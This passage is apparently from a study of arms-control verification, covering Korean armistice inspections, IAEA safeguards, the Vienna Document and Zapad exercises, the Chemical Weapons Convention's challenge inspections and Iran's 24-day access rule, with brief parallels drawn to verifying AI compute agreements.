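Inspections in the South went much better at first. The United Nations Command reported its troop rotations and shipments, and teams checked them, though Grafström thought the Command was careless with its paperwork. Sweden and Switzerland tried to get both sides to adopt the same inspection routine, but failed. From April 1954 the South copied the North's restrictions. Inspectors no longer saw original documents, and they had to apply in advance to watch troops arrive.

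By 1956 these restrictions were "massive", according to *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), a report by that year's Swiss delegate that Swiss historians published decades later. The Command had handed much of the work at the ports to South Korean services and limited the inspectors' movements, mainly to avoid incidents with hostile South Koreans. It also proposed that inspectors view the ports from a helicopter instead of from the ground. Real thought conditions in the South had become almost impossible to reconcile with the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members rarely complained, and he believed this was probably because they wanted the commission to survive no matter what.

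Real's report contradicts the Command's claim in May 1956 that it had fully cooperated with inspectors. He was well placed to judge, and he had little reason to exaggerate the Command's faults because he represented one of the two countries it had nominated.

The restrictions were partly due to fear of spying. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) relayed the UN commander's complaint that the Communist members were exploiting the inspections in ways that seriously harmed his forces. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which access that reveals a violation also reveals the inspected side's military strength. The even split of the inspection teams made the problem worse, because every team that watched American supplies at Pusan included officers from two Soviet allies.

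### The end of inspection, and then of the ban

By the spring of 1954, the neutral governments had lost confidence in their task. Smith (1954), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea*, summarises a Swedish note warning that the commission could not ensure that the limits on military strength were being observed. The Swiss echoed this warning. Sweden had expected a political conference to end its work within a reasonable time. American officials replied that the Swedes and Swiss in the North were deterring worse violations.

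The UN commander disagreed, and on 31 January 1955 he proposed abolishing the commission and, in Jonsson's account, cancelling paragraphs 13(c) and 13(d) as well. That August the Command agreed to the smaller step of cutting the inspected ports from five to three on each side. China and North Korea then proposed cutting them to one. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) gives Washington's reasons for refusing. The Command would have had to either close its other ports, which would be expensive and leave its supplies vulnerable to air attack, or face constant demands to inspect them. Washington also saw no reason to think the other side would start using its official ports. Some allies were uneasy about ending inspections altogether. Belgium opposed any unilateral action that seemed to depart from the armistice, and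 the Netherlands wanted some kind of control to continue.

On 31 May 1956 the Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. Its representative, General Robert Gard, accused the North of violations and the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstruction. He also said that the North had filed only 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the Command had filed 1,969. The missing aircraft are stronger evidence of violations than the difference in totals, because a side that imported less would have had less to report. The two sides also used different reporting procedures, according to a 1954 letter summarised by Dodis (1954), a database of Swiss diplomatic documents.

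Gard's final letter arrived on the evening of 8 June. The commission met after midnight and recalled its teams from both halves of the country. The Command still promised to respect the ban on reinforcements. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on a report to the UN that August quotes the legal justification for the suspension, which was that it was a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken. The armistice allowed amendments only by mutual agreement, and Jonsson concludes that the suspension violated it.

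The ban lasted another year. In May 1957 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would bring in atomic warheads. At a meeting on 21 June, the Command declared that it no longer considered itself bound by paragraph 13(d). According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, this would remain so until the military balance was restored and the other side showed it was willing to comply. The North's representative replied that the Americans wanted to turn South Korea into a base for atomic warfare.

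Washington's records suggest that illegal imports were not its only reason for suspending 13(d). In *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (Parsons)*, written in November, Parsons (1956) saw no justification for suspending it, because the other side was not staging a sharp build-up at the time. The UN Command could get the new equipment it wanted through a "liberal interpretation" of the replacement rule. Parsons recorded that the UN commander did not want to report the new types, and that the Command had failed to keep proper records of the worn-out weapons it was entitled to replace. The commander therefore had reasons to want 13(d) suspended even if the North had complied fully. The complaint that inspection had failed was still accurate, and the Swedes, who had no weapons to bring in, had made it two years earlier.

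### Whether the clause emptied the ban

Grafström blamed the design. He predicted that the commission could not stop either side from smuggling weapons, and thought that effective control would need at least about a hundred inspection sites instead of five. Even if the North had been completely honest at Manpo and Sinuiju, inspectors there would not have detected an aircraft that flew straight from China to an inland airfield.

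Jonsson puts more weight on the distrust that the war left behind, and the inspection at Uiju supports his view. The team reached an unlisted place there but learned almost nothing, because the base commander would not show it the records. If inspectors had been allowed into a hundred ports, North Korea might have staged a display of apples at each one.

Paragraph 28 allowed inspections outside the listed ports, but the clause gave each side's friends half the votes on whether and how to conduct them. That voting arrangement, rather than the list of ports, nullified the ban. With a fifth, truly neutral member, or a "red light" rule that let inspections proceed despite a deadlock, the team would have reached Uiju sooner. It still could not have made the base commander open his records, and the agreement's only response to a proven violation was more negotiation between the two armies. Distrust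 would probably have defeated a better clause too, but more slowly and with more political damage to whoever obstructed it.

The ban lost its practical effect on the two sides at different times, and it restricted the North much less from the start. The Command's supplies came through harbours where outsiders could see them, so American troops made do with old weapons while the North modernised, as TIME complained. Parsons considered the ban in paragraph 13(d) the most important part of the armistice after the ceasefire itself, even with no inspectors left to check compliance. He argued that without it the other side could legally bring in anything it liked without reporting it.

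The commission continued after its inspections ended. Both sides came to value it as a sign that the armistice was still in force. Its Polish, Swedish and Swiss members met in Warsaw in April 2026.

### The arithmetic of a list

Suppose an agreement lists N sites, violations are taking place at k of them, and inspectors visit n sites at random. If they always recognise a violation when they see one, the chance that they find at least one is

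1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of different ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is the chance that every site the inspectors choose is clean. With 100 sites, violations at 5 of them and 10 inspections, the chance of finding one is about 42 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 45 sites. The odds in the test-ban talks for three and seven inspections come from the same formula.

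Inspectors have no chance of finding a violation at an unlisted site, even if they visit all 100 listed sites. Similarly, an AI agreement that limited inspections to registered data centres would miss violations at undeclared ones.

Suppose that weapons could enter North Korea at 100 places, which is Grafström's round figure, and that smugglers use five of them. Five teams stationed permanently at known ports will catch nothing, because the smugglers will avoid those ports. If the same teams could move each week to new places, chosen at random and without warning, they would have a 23 per cent chance of catching a shipment in any one week and about a 93 per cent chance over ten weeks. The right to inspect anywhere would have been more useful than many additional fixed teams, but neither side was prepared to grant it.

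### Safeguards on declared material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members, except the five recognised nuclear powers, from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. It does not ban nuclear energy, although a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Mayhew and colleagues note that an American government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, had warned against this arrangement in 1946, arguing that inspection "superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy" would not be an adequate safeguard.

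The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's members negotiated a standard text for these agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities anywhere under the state's control. The state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration by taking samples and measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

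Legally, the agreement also covers material that a government hides. But its stated technical objective is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities, and its routine inspection rights are based on what the state has declared. Inspectors normally have access only to records and to "strategic points", which the agency selects when it examines a plant's design. A strategic point might be the pool where a reactor stores used fuel or a tank where a plant measures dissolved plutonium, but not a neighbouring workshop where the state has declared no nuclear material.

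A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The smaller this quantity is, the more inspectors have to do. If a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a state must empty four to divert 8 kilograms. By the formula above, inspectors who open 16 containers at random have about an even chance of finding an empty one. If 4 kilograms were enough for a bomb, the state would need to empty only two containers, and inspectors would have to open 30 for the same chance. Some critics of the agency argue that a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kilograms.

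Large plants are harder to check because plutonium in solution cannot be counted like containers. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error can be as large as 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not show that enough plutonium for a bomb was missing, so the agency also uses cameras, seals and frequent inspections.

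The standard agreement also lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't forbid. In practice this means submarine fuel, an option some European governments wanted to keep when they negotiated the treaty. The state must tell the agency how much material it is withdrawing and promise not to use it in weapons. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the reporting arrangements, but it has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets.

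American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, and a single reactor can hold hundreds of kilograms of it. Five hundred kilograms would be about twenty significant quantities, and inspectors would have no access to it for years. No state used the clause for decades, but Australia and Brazil have now begun talks with the agency about special arrangements. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain, and Brazil is building its own. Australia is due to receive its reactors as sealed units, which would make the fuel very difficult to remove, but another country could claim the same exclusion for fuel it made itself.

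States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the standard agreement. To qualify, a state must have no more than ten tonnes of natural uranium, which the agency counts as one significant quantity, and meet other limits. The original version suspended routine inspections and most reports, so the agency could not check that a state's holdings were that small. In 2005 the board restored the agency's right to inspect and closed the protocol to states that had a nuclear facility or had decided to build one, but states with the old version had to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia kept the old version until the end of 2024, while it was building a research reactor.

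### Iraq in 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Its declared material included highly enriched fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Until the Gulf War, the agency's inspectors regularly confirmed that none of this material was missing. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq was also building a production plant at Tarmiya, which it had not declared.

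After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq as a condition of the ceasefire. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, they tried to enter a military site at Fallujah. While guards held them at the gate, trucks drove away with large magnets for separating uranium isotopes. Inspectors photographed the convoy as Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme, which had employed thousands of people.

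The agency's earlier conclusion about the declared fuel had been correct, but it was a mistake to treat it as reassurance about Iraq as a whole. Safeguards gave Iraq a reason to build a costly secret programme instead of using its reactor fuel, but this effect was limited. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash programme to extract uranium from the safeguarded fuel for one bomb. Allied bombing interrupted the work.

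Like the Korean armistice, the standard agreement already allowed for inspections outside the listed places. The agency can request a "special inspection" at other locations if it considers its information inadequate. It had never used this power to look for a hidden site in Iraq, partly because it had little information of its own about where to look. In 1992 its board reaffirmed the power and called on states to supply design information as soon as they decide to build a facility.

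In 1993 North Korea tested the agency's power to request special inspections. Laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where it might have hidden the waste. The agency asked for a special inspection in February. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board decides by vote, so North Korea's friends could not produce the kind of deadlock that had delayed the armistice inspectors' visit to Uiju forty years earlier. The board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, but North Korea still did not let the inspectors in.

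### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to the standard one. It requires them to declare much more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit any place on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. Under these rules they could have asked to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

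Nuclear inspectors can request access to places that a state has not declared, to take environmental samples. Enrichment and plutonium work leave microscopic particles on walls and equipment, and a laboratory can often tell from a cotton swab what kind of work produced them. A government that clears out a building before inspectors arrive may still leave evidence. A state can also ask for managed access to protect its secrets.

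The Additional Protocol lets inspectors check more of what the treaty forbids, but it doesn't give them the freedom they had in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency may not use this access mechanically or systematically, and it usually needs a specific reason to request access outside declared places. Satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other governments can supply a reason, but a small centrifuge plant in an ordinary industrial building may never attract attention. A state can also contest a request, and the protocol sets no final deadline for settling the dispute. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran added a deadline, but only for that country.

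More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. Adopting one remains voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt, among others, have long declined. In a state without one, inspectors work mainly from the state's own declaration, much as they did in Iraq before 1991.

Bomb design is even harder to inspect. Without using any nuclear material, a government can run computer simulations or test the conventional explosives that would compress a bomb's core. The treaty forbids making a weapon, but the agency's powers are tied to nuclear material and the industry that produces it, so it has no clear right to search for design work that involves neither. Its inspectors may have to wait until the designers need uranium or plutonium. By then, a state that has prepared everything else might need only weeks to finish a bomb, and the treaty allows it to withdraw on three months' notice.

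## Thresholds, exemptions and refusals in the inspection rules

Nuclear inspectors' powers depend on the presence of nuclear material. Other agreements allow inspection when an activity involves a certain number of troops or a listed chemical, and sometimes a government may refuse inspection altogether. A government that knows these rules can arrange its activities to avoid inspection.

### Military exercises just below the limit

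The Vienna Document is a set of political commitments among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), meant to reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's military exercise for the start of an attack. Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe* gives the thresholds in the document's 2011 edition. A government must announce a land exercise 42 days ahead if it involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns. At 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, it must also invite observers from every other member. Governments lowered the thresholds over the years as armies and exercises shrank.

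In the 1999 edition, reproduced by the European history archive CVCE (2005), troops count together only if they take part in a single activity under a single operational command. Under the same edition, exercises that begin without warning to the troops are exempt from advance notice. The government gives notice when the troops start, and it needs to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

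The exemption is sensible because a general can't test how fast a brigade responds to an alarm if 56 foreign governments have known the date for six weeks. But it depends only on whether the soldiers knew in advance, so a general staff can plan a "snap" exercise for months and still qualify. Russia held six large snap exercises in 2013. Anthony reports that the exercise in February 2014 appears to have put forces in position for the operation in Crimea and hidden the movement of others. Some later exercises reportedly involved about 150,000 troops, according to NATO (2017).

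Zapad 2017, a joint exercise by Russia and Belarus from 14 to 20 September 2017, was not a snap exercise. The two governments announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that requires observers. According to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus* (2017), about 10,200 of them would be in Belarus, which notified the other OSCE members of the exercise on 2 August. Russia did not give notice of its part because it said that far fewer troops would exercise on its territory than the 9,000 that require notification.

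Outsiders disagreed widely about the real number. Igor Sutyagin of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London collected other governments' estimates and made his own forecast in RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). He later lowered his total in RUSI's *RDS Special* (2017), after listing the units he could identify from open sources. Kofman (2017) followed the exercise day by day and reached a similar figure in *What actually happened during Zapad 2017*. Ben Hodges, the commander of US ground forces in Europe, gave a rough guess in *40,000 troops in Russian war games* (2017). Nordwall (2017) reports NATO's much higher claim in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*.

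| Source of the figure | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 12,700 | |
| Sutyagin | 65,000–70,000 | About 48,000, with 23,000 in the official areas |
| Polish general staff | About 100,000 | |
| Lithuania | 140,000 | |
| Ukraine | 240,000 | |
| Hodges | | More than 40,000 |
| Kofman | | No more than 45,000 |
| Estimate in NATO's magazine | | 60,000–70,000 |
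| NATO, as Nordwall reports | | Nearly 100,000 |

Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017*, found no visible evidence for the figure of 100,000 troops that senior NATO officials used before and after the exercise. The lower estimates still differ because Russia ran many exercises that week. Russia typically says that simultaneous exercises nearby fall under separate commands, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence website. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American specialist on the Russian military, told Business Insider (*Russia just finished the Zapad military exercises that freaked out NATO*, 2017) that the official count for Belarus and nearby parts of Russia was "probably fairly accurate", but that the trick was the other official exercises around it.

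The declared figures can be checked against Sutyagin's list without counting those other exercises. The official announcement named three training ranges in Russia. The units whose strength he estimated on those ranges add up to about 7,100 men, against a declared 2,500. Belarus reported 10,175 troops on its own territory, so the total would be roughly 17,300, well above 13,000. This is good evidence of undercounting but not proof, because Sutyagin worked from the usual size of each unit, and his forecast had assumed two whole regiments where he later found only one battalion from each. RUSI calls the exercise a "possible" violation.

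It is harder to prove that Russia split the exercise on purpose. The best evidence is a pattern over several years. According to NATO's figures, Russia announced 100,000 troops for its 2014 exercise in the east and 95,000 for its 2015 exercise in the centre of the country, where the Vienna Document does not apply. For every annual exercise in the west and south between 2008 and 2017, it announced 8,000 to 12,700. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, said in 2008 that the figures for that year's exercise were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. No Russian general said this about Zapad 2017, although the army's commander said afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise".

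To prove a violation, other governments would need the orders that show who commanded which units. Kofman describes an effort to put the forces in the theatre under one joint command, which would support the charge that Russia split one large exercise into smaller ones, but he considers it debatable which exercises belonged to the Zapad scenario. Giles observes that only a member of the planning committee could know which ones did, and that counting the same way would turn NATO's small, unrelated exercises into one enormous one. He still regards Russia's misreporting as an established way of evading the rules.

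Russia can also spread an exercise over time. Its officials said the 2016 exercise in the south involved 120,000 troops in all, but no more than 12,500 at once. The Vienna Document's notification rule counts the troops involved "at any time during the activity", so staggering the units may be lawful even if it defeats the rule's purpose. A limit on training compute would raise the same question if a developer divided one large training run into several smaller ones.

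In January 2022 Russia told the OSCE that a new exercise with Belarus was below the notification threshold, the British diplomat Ankur Narayan recalled four years later in *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations*. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. It had already stopped accepting inspections and visits, citing COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association (2023). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reports that Russia then withheld its annual data on its forces. In a statement on the OSCE website, Russia accuses Czechia and Ukraine of failing to send their annual calendars of exercises.

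Belarus halved its part of Zapad 2025, which removed its duty to invite observers, but it invited every OSCE member anyway, according to Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025). Belarus said its part involved 7,000 troops. Vladimir Putin then announced that 100,000 were taking part in the whole exercise (AFP, *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills*, 2025). Lithuania's intelligence service estimated at most 30,000 (VSD, *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine*). Russia had a reason to announce a small number in 2017, but by 2025 much of its army was fighting in Ukraine and it had a reason to announce a large one.

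### A ban on purposes and inspection by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Its definition of a toxic chemical, as reproduced by India's national authority, NACWC, covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it comes from or how it is made. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. For example, a waterworks may keep the chlorine it needs to treat water, but the convention bans using that chlorine in a bomb.

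Inspectors cannot see what someone intends to do with a chemical, so routine inspection follows lists. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* describes three schedules of chemicals, which governments chose for their toxicity, their history in war and their commercial use. A separate set of rules covers factories that make other organic chemicals, since a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make nerve agents. The main annual thresholds are:

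| Category | Examples | Amount that requires a declaration | Amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Any, except up to 100 g in a laboratory for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients for nerve agents and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
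| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many pesticides and solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The British department responsible for the convention, DESNZ, accordingly tells companies that most declared industrial facilities, but not all, are eligible for inspection.

The duty to declare a chemical depends on its concentration as well as its quantity. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, agreed that companies need not declare mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. Suppose a factory makes 500 tonnes a year of a liquid that is 25 per cent phosgene. The liquid contains 125 tonnes of phosgene, more than four times the declaration threshold, but the company need not declare it because the mixture is too dilute. Without a concentration limit,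 governments would have to declare many ordinary commercial products that contain a trace of a listed chemical.

These thresholds limit only what inspectors see routinely, and using a smaller quantity or an unlisted chemical as a weapon is still illegal. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but the Syrian air force violated the convention when it dropped chlorine cylinders on towns.

### The Novichok agents

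Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. One of the programme's scientists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed its existence in 1992, a few months before the convention opened for signature, and he published chemical structures in a book in 2008. Member governments still did not put the agents on the schedules. Those that knew about them had a respectable reason, because other governments and terrorists could learn what to make from a public list that named a new nerve agent.

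Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in September 2017 OPCW inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed the last of them. In March 2018 someone put a Novichok agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied any involvement. As with Iraq's reactor fuel, inspectors had correctly verified the declared stock, but their work gave little evidence about anything undeclared.

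In November 2019 the members agreed to add several families of these agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention began. The change took effect in June 2020. Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW found that the poison in his blood resembled the newly listed agents in structure but was not on the list.

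An earlier listing probably would not have prevented either poisoning. The convention already required Russia to declare any chemical weapon it possessed, listed or not. A government that ignores this duty would be unlikely to report a Schedule 1 laboratory, and an assassin needs so little poison that a very small workshop could make it. Listing helps against larger programmes because it limits a country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and requires it to let inspectors into the facilities that make them for permitted purposes. It also affects what inspectors may look for in a sample when they investigate a suspicion.

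### From request to report

Routine inspectors go to declared plants, so the convention also allows challenge inspections of any place under a member's control. Article IX (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) encourages members to question each other first and gives the questioned state ten days to answer. But a suspicious member may skip this step and request an inspection at once.

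The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council at the same time. It must identify the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members do not vote against it. UNIDIR describes this as a "red light" rule. Under the nuclear test ban's "green light" rule, 22 of 51 council members can prevent an inspection by not voting for it.

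*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the next steps. The host learns which site the inspectors want to visit at least 12 hours before they land. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The accuser may send an observer. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal.

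At the airport, the two sides discuss the perimeter of the area to be inspected. If the host objects to the requested perimeter, it has 24 hours to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the original area. The host must take the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, and if they still disagree, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host must let the inspectors into the area they originally requested within 108 hours of their arrival. Including the 12 hours' notice, a host can have five full days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. Declared facilities have shorter deadlines.

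The rules limit what a host can do with those days. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph the exits, search departing lorries and take air, soil and wipe samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. The host could therefore easily remove a notebook or a small flask unnoticed, though it would have difficulty doing so with a reactor vessel.

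Inside the site, the inspectors work under managed access. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers, restrict parts of the site to individual inspectors, or ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings. Suppose a site has 50 buildings, three of them contain evidence, and the inspectors may enter any ten. By the formula for site lists, they have about an even chance of choosing at least one of the three. Whenever the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the accusation.

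The host may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the three schedules and their breakdown products. This protects a company's secret formula, but it could also conceal a new nerve agent. Before Novichok agents were added to the schedules in June 2020, such an analysis could have found no listed chemical in a sample full of Novichok. Even after that, it could have missed the poison in Navalny's blood, which was still unlisted. A host that insisted on the restriction would still have to explain to the inspectors in some other way what the substance was.

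The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors then report the facts they found and how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council considers whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost. If the Council thinks further action is necessary, it can make recommendations to the conference of all members.

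### The inspection nobody has requested

No challenge inspection has taken place, and no member is known to have requested one, though the OPCW holds exercises to practise for them. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but members have openly accused each other of violations for years without using the procedure to settle the matter. The United States has made several accusations, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay.

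Sometimes members had a more convenient procedure than requesting an inspection. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on British soil, which needed no cooperation from Russia. In Syria, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reported attacks. The mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who (International Peace Institute, 2017). In 2018, the members gave the OPCW the power to identify the attackers. In October 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia about Navalny's poisoning under Article IX, and Russia replied with questions of its own. None of the 45 then requested an inspection.

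These alternatives work when there are victims and an attack site to examine. They do not help with a suspected secret factory, so other reasons must explain why nobody has demanded to inspect one. The accuser has to supply information, which may expose an agent or a satellite's capabilities. Inspectors may find an innocent-looking building after five days' notice, and the accused government can then claim that the inspection cleared it of wrongdoing. That government can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country.

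A government considering a request therefore faces definite drawbacks and doubtful benefits. The benefits grow if the accused refuses entry, because many governments would take a refusal as a sign of guilt. But a government that already believes its own intelligence can make the accusation without an inspection. The long disuse probably makes governments more reluctant, since a first request would be a much more hostile act than a request under a procedure in regular use. Some officials and analysts worried years ago that the procedure would lose its deterrent effect if nobody used it soon.

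### The American exceptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host state restrict access but not refuse an inspection. Only the Executive Council can call one off. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, nevertheless allows the president to deny a request to inspect any American facility if he decides the inspection may threaten national security. This power covers both routine and challenge inspections.

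The act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. Inspectors normally analyse samples on site, so this matters mainly when a result is disputed. The convention then requires analysis by at least two laboratories that the OPCW has approved. In an American case both would have to be in the United States, and a foreign government might not trust their findings. Under a third exception, mixtures with less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical are exempt from reports and routine inspection. A liquid that is 70 per cent phosgene is therefore exempt in the United States, although the international threshold is 30 per cent.

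Supporters of the exceptions had constitutional and commercial reasons. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans, including companies, from unreasonable searches, and a foreign inspector who enters a private factory without the owner's consent is arguably conducting one. American chemical companies supported the convention but worried that inspectors would expose trade secrets. A sample can reveal an unpatented process, and a company has little recourse if a foreign laboratory leaks the information.

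These reasons justify some of the exceptions better than others. The convention lets a government consider its constitutional duties on property and searches when deciding how much access to grant, as long as it does not use them to conceal a violation. Congress addressed the Fourth Amendment by requiring a warrant when an owner refuses consent. The president's power to refuse an inspection adds nothing to an owner's rights, since it depends on national security and would also apply to a government laboratory. The commercial argument for keeping samples in the country is stronger, although managed access already lets a host restrict what the analysts look for.

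Critics, including Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argued that other governments would copy the exceptions. If an American president can turn inspectors away on grounds of national security, the United States cannot easily object when Iran or Russia does the same. A country with something to hide would gain far more from such a law than the United States would. The ban on exporting samples would do similar damage if many countries adopted it, because inspectors would have to rely on laboratories controlled by the state they were investigating.

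No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection. The critics' prediction is hard to test, because no government has been willing to request a challenge inspection, so none has had the chance to refuse one on the American model. Even unused, the law weakens the convention's promise of inspection "anywhere without delay", because another government cannot be sure that an American site is open to inspection until it asks.

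### Twenty-four days in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries tried to prevent Iran from refusing inspectors access indefinitely. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and to apply the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol. The protocol has no deadline for resolving access disputes, so the deal set one.

The agency first had to give Iran the reasons for its concern and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access. The two then had 14 days to agree on a visit or some other way of resolving the concern. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days. The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Five votes were enough for a decision,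 so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

Critics objected that Iran could remove a lot in 24 days. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, warned that the delay would most hinder the search for small undeclared facilities, where inspectors were already weakest. The 24 days also began only with the formal request for access, so the preliminary questions gave Iran extra warning. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, answered that work with uranium leaves traces that are very difficult to clean up in that time.

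Earlier inspections in Iran support both of them. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. At Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in 2004, and their samples showed no nuclear material. Satellite images revealed the demolition, which was suspicious but did not show what had been there.

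What Iran could hide in 24 days therefore depended on the kind of work. It could not have dismantled a large enrichment plant and removed every particle in that time, especially under satellite observation. But it could have moved computers, documents or equipment for testing conventional explosives, which need not contain uranium. For detecting that kind of work, a limit of 24 days was little better than one of several months, and even the five days of a chemical weapons challenge inspection might be too long. The deadline was still an improvement on the Additional Protocol alone. Critics were comparing it with inspection at any time and place, which Iran had never accepted.

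The procedure also depended on who belonged to the commission. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the remaining Western members had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China to reach five. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared places where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused until late August, and the commission never forced it to grant access.

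The deal is no longer in operation. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany used the deal's procedure to bring back UN sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared the agreement over. The 24-day deadline ended with it, which left the agency to rely on special inspections. North Korea had refused one in 1993.

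## When the need to verify made a rule broader or firmer

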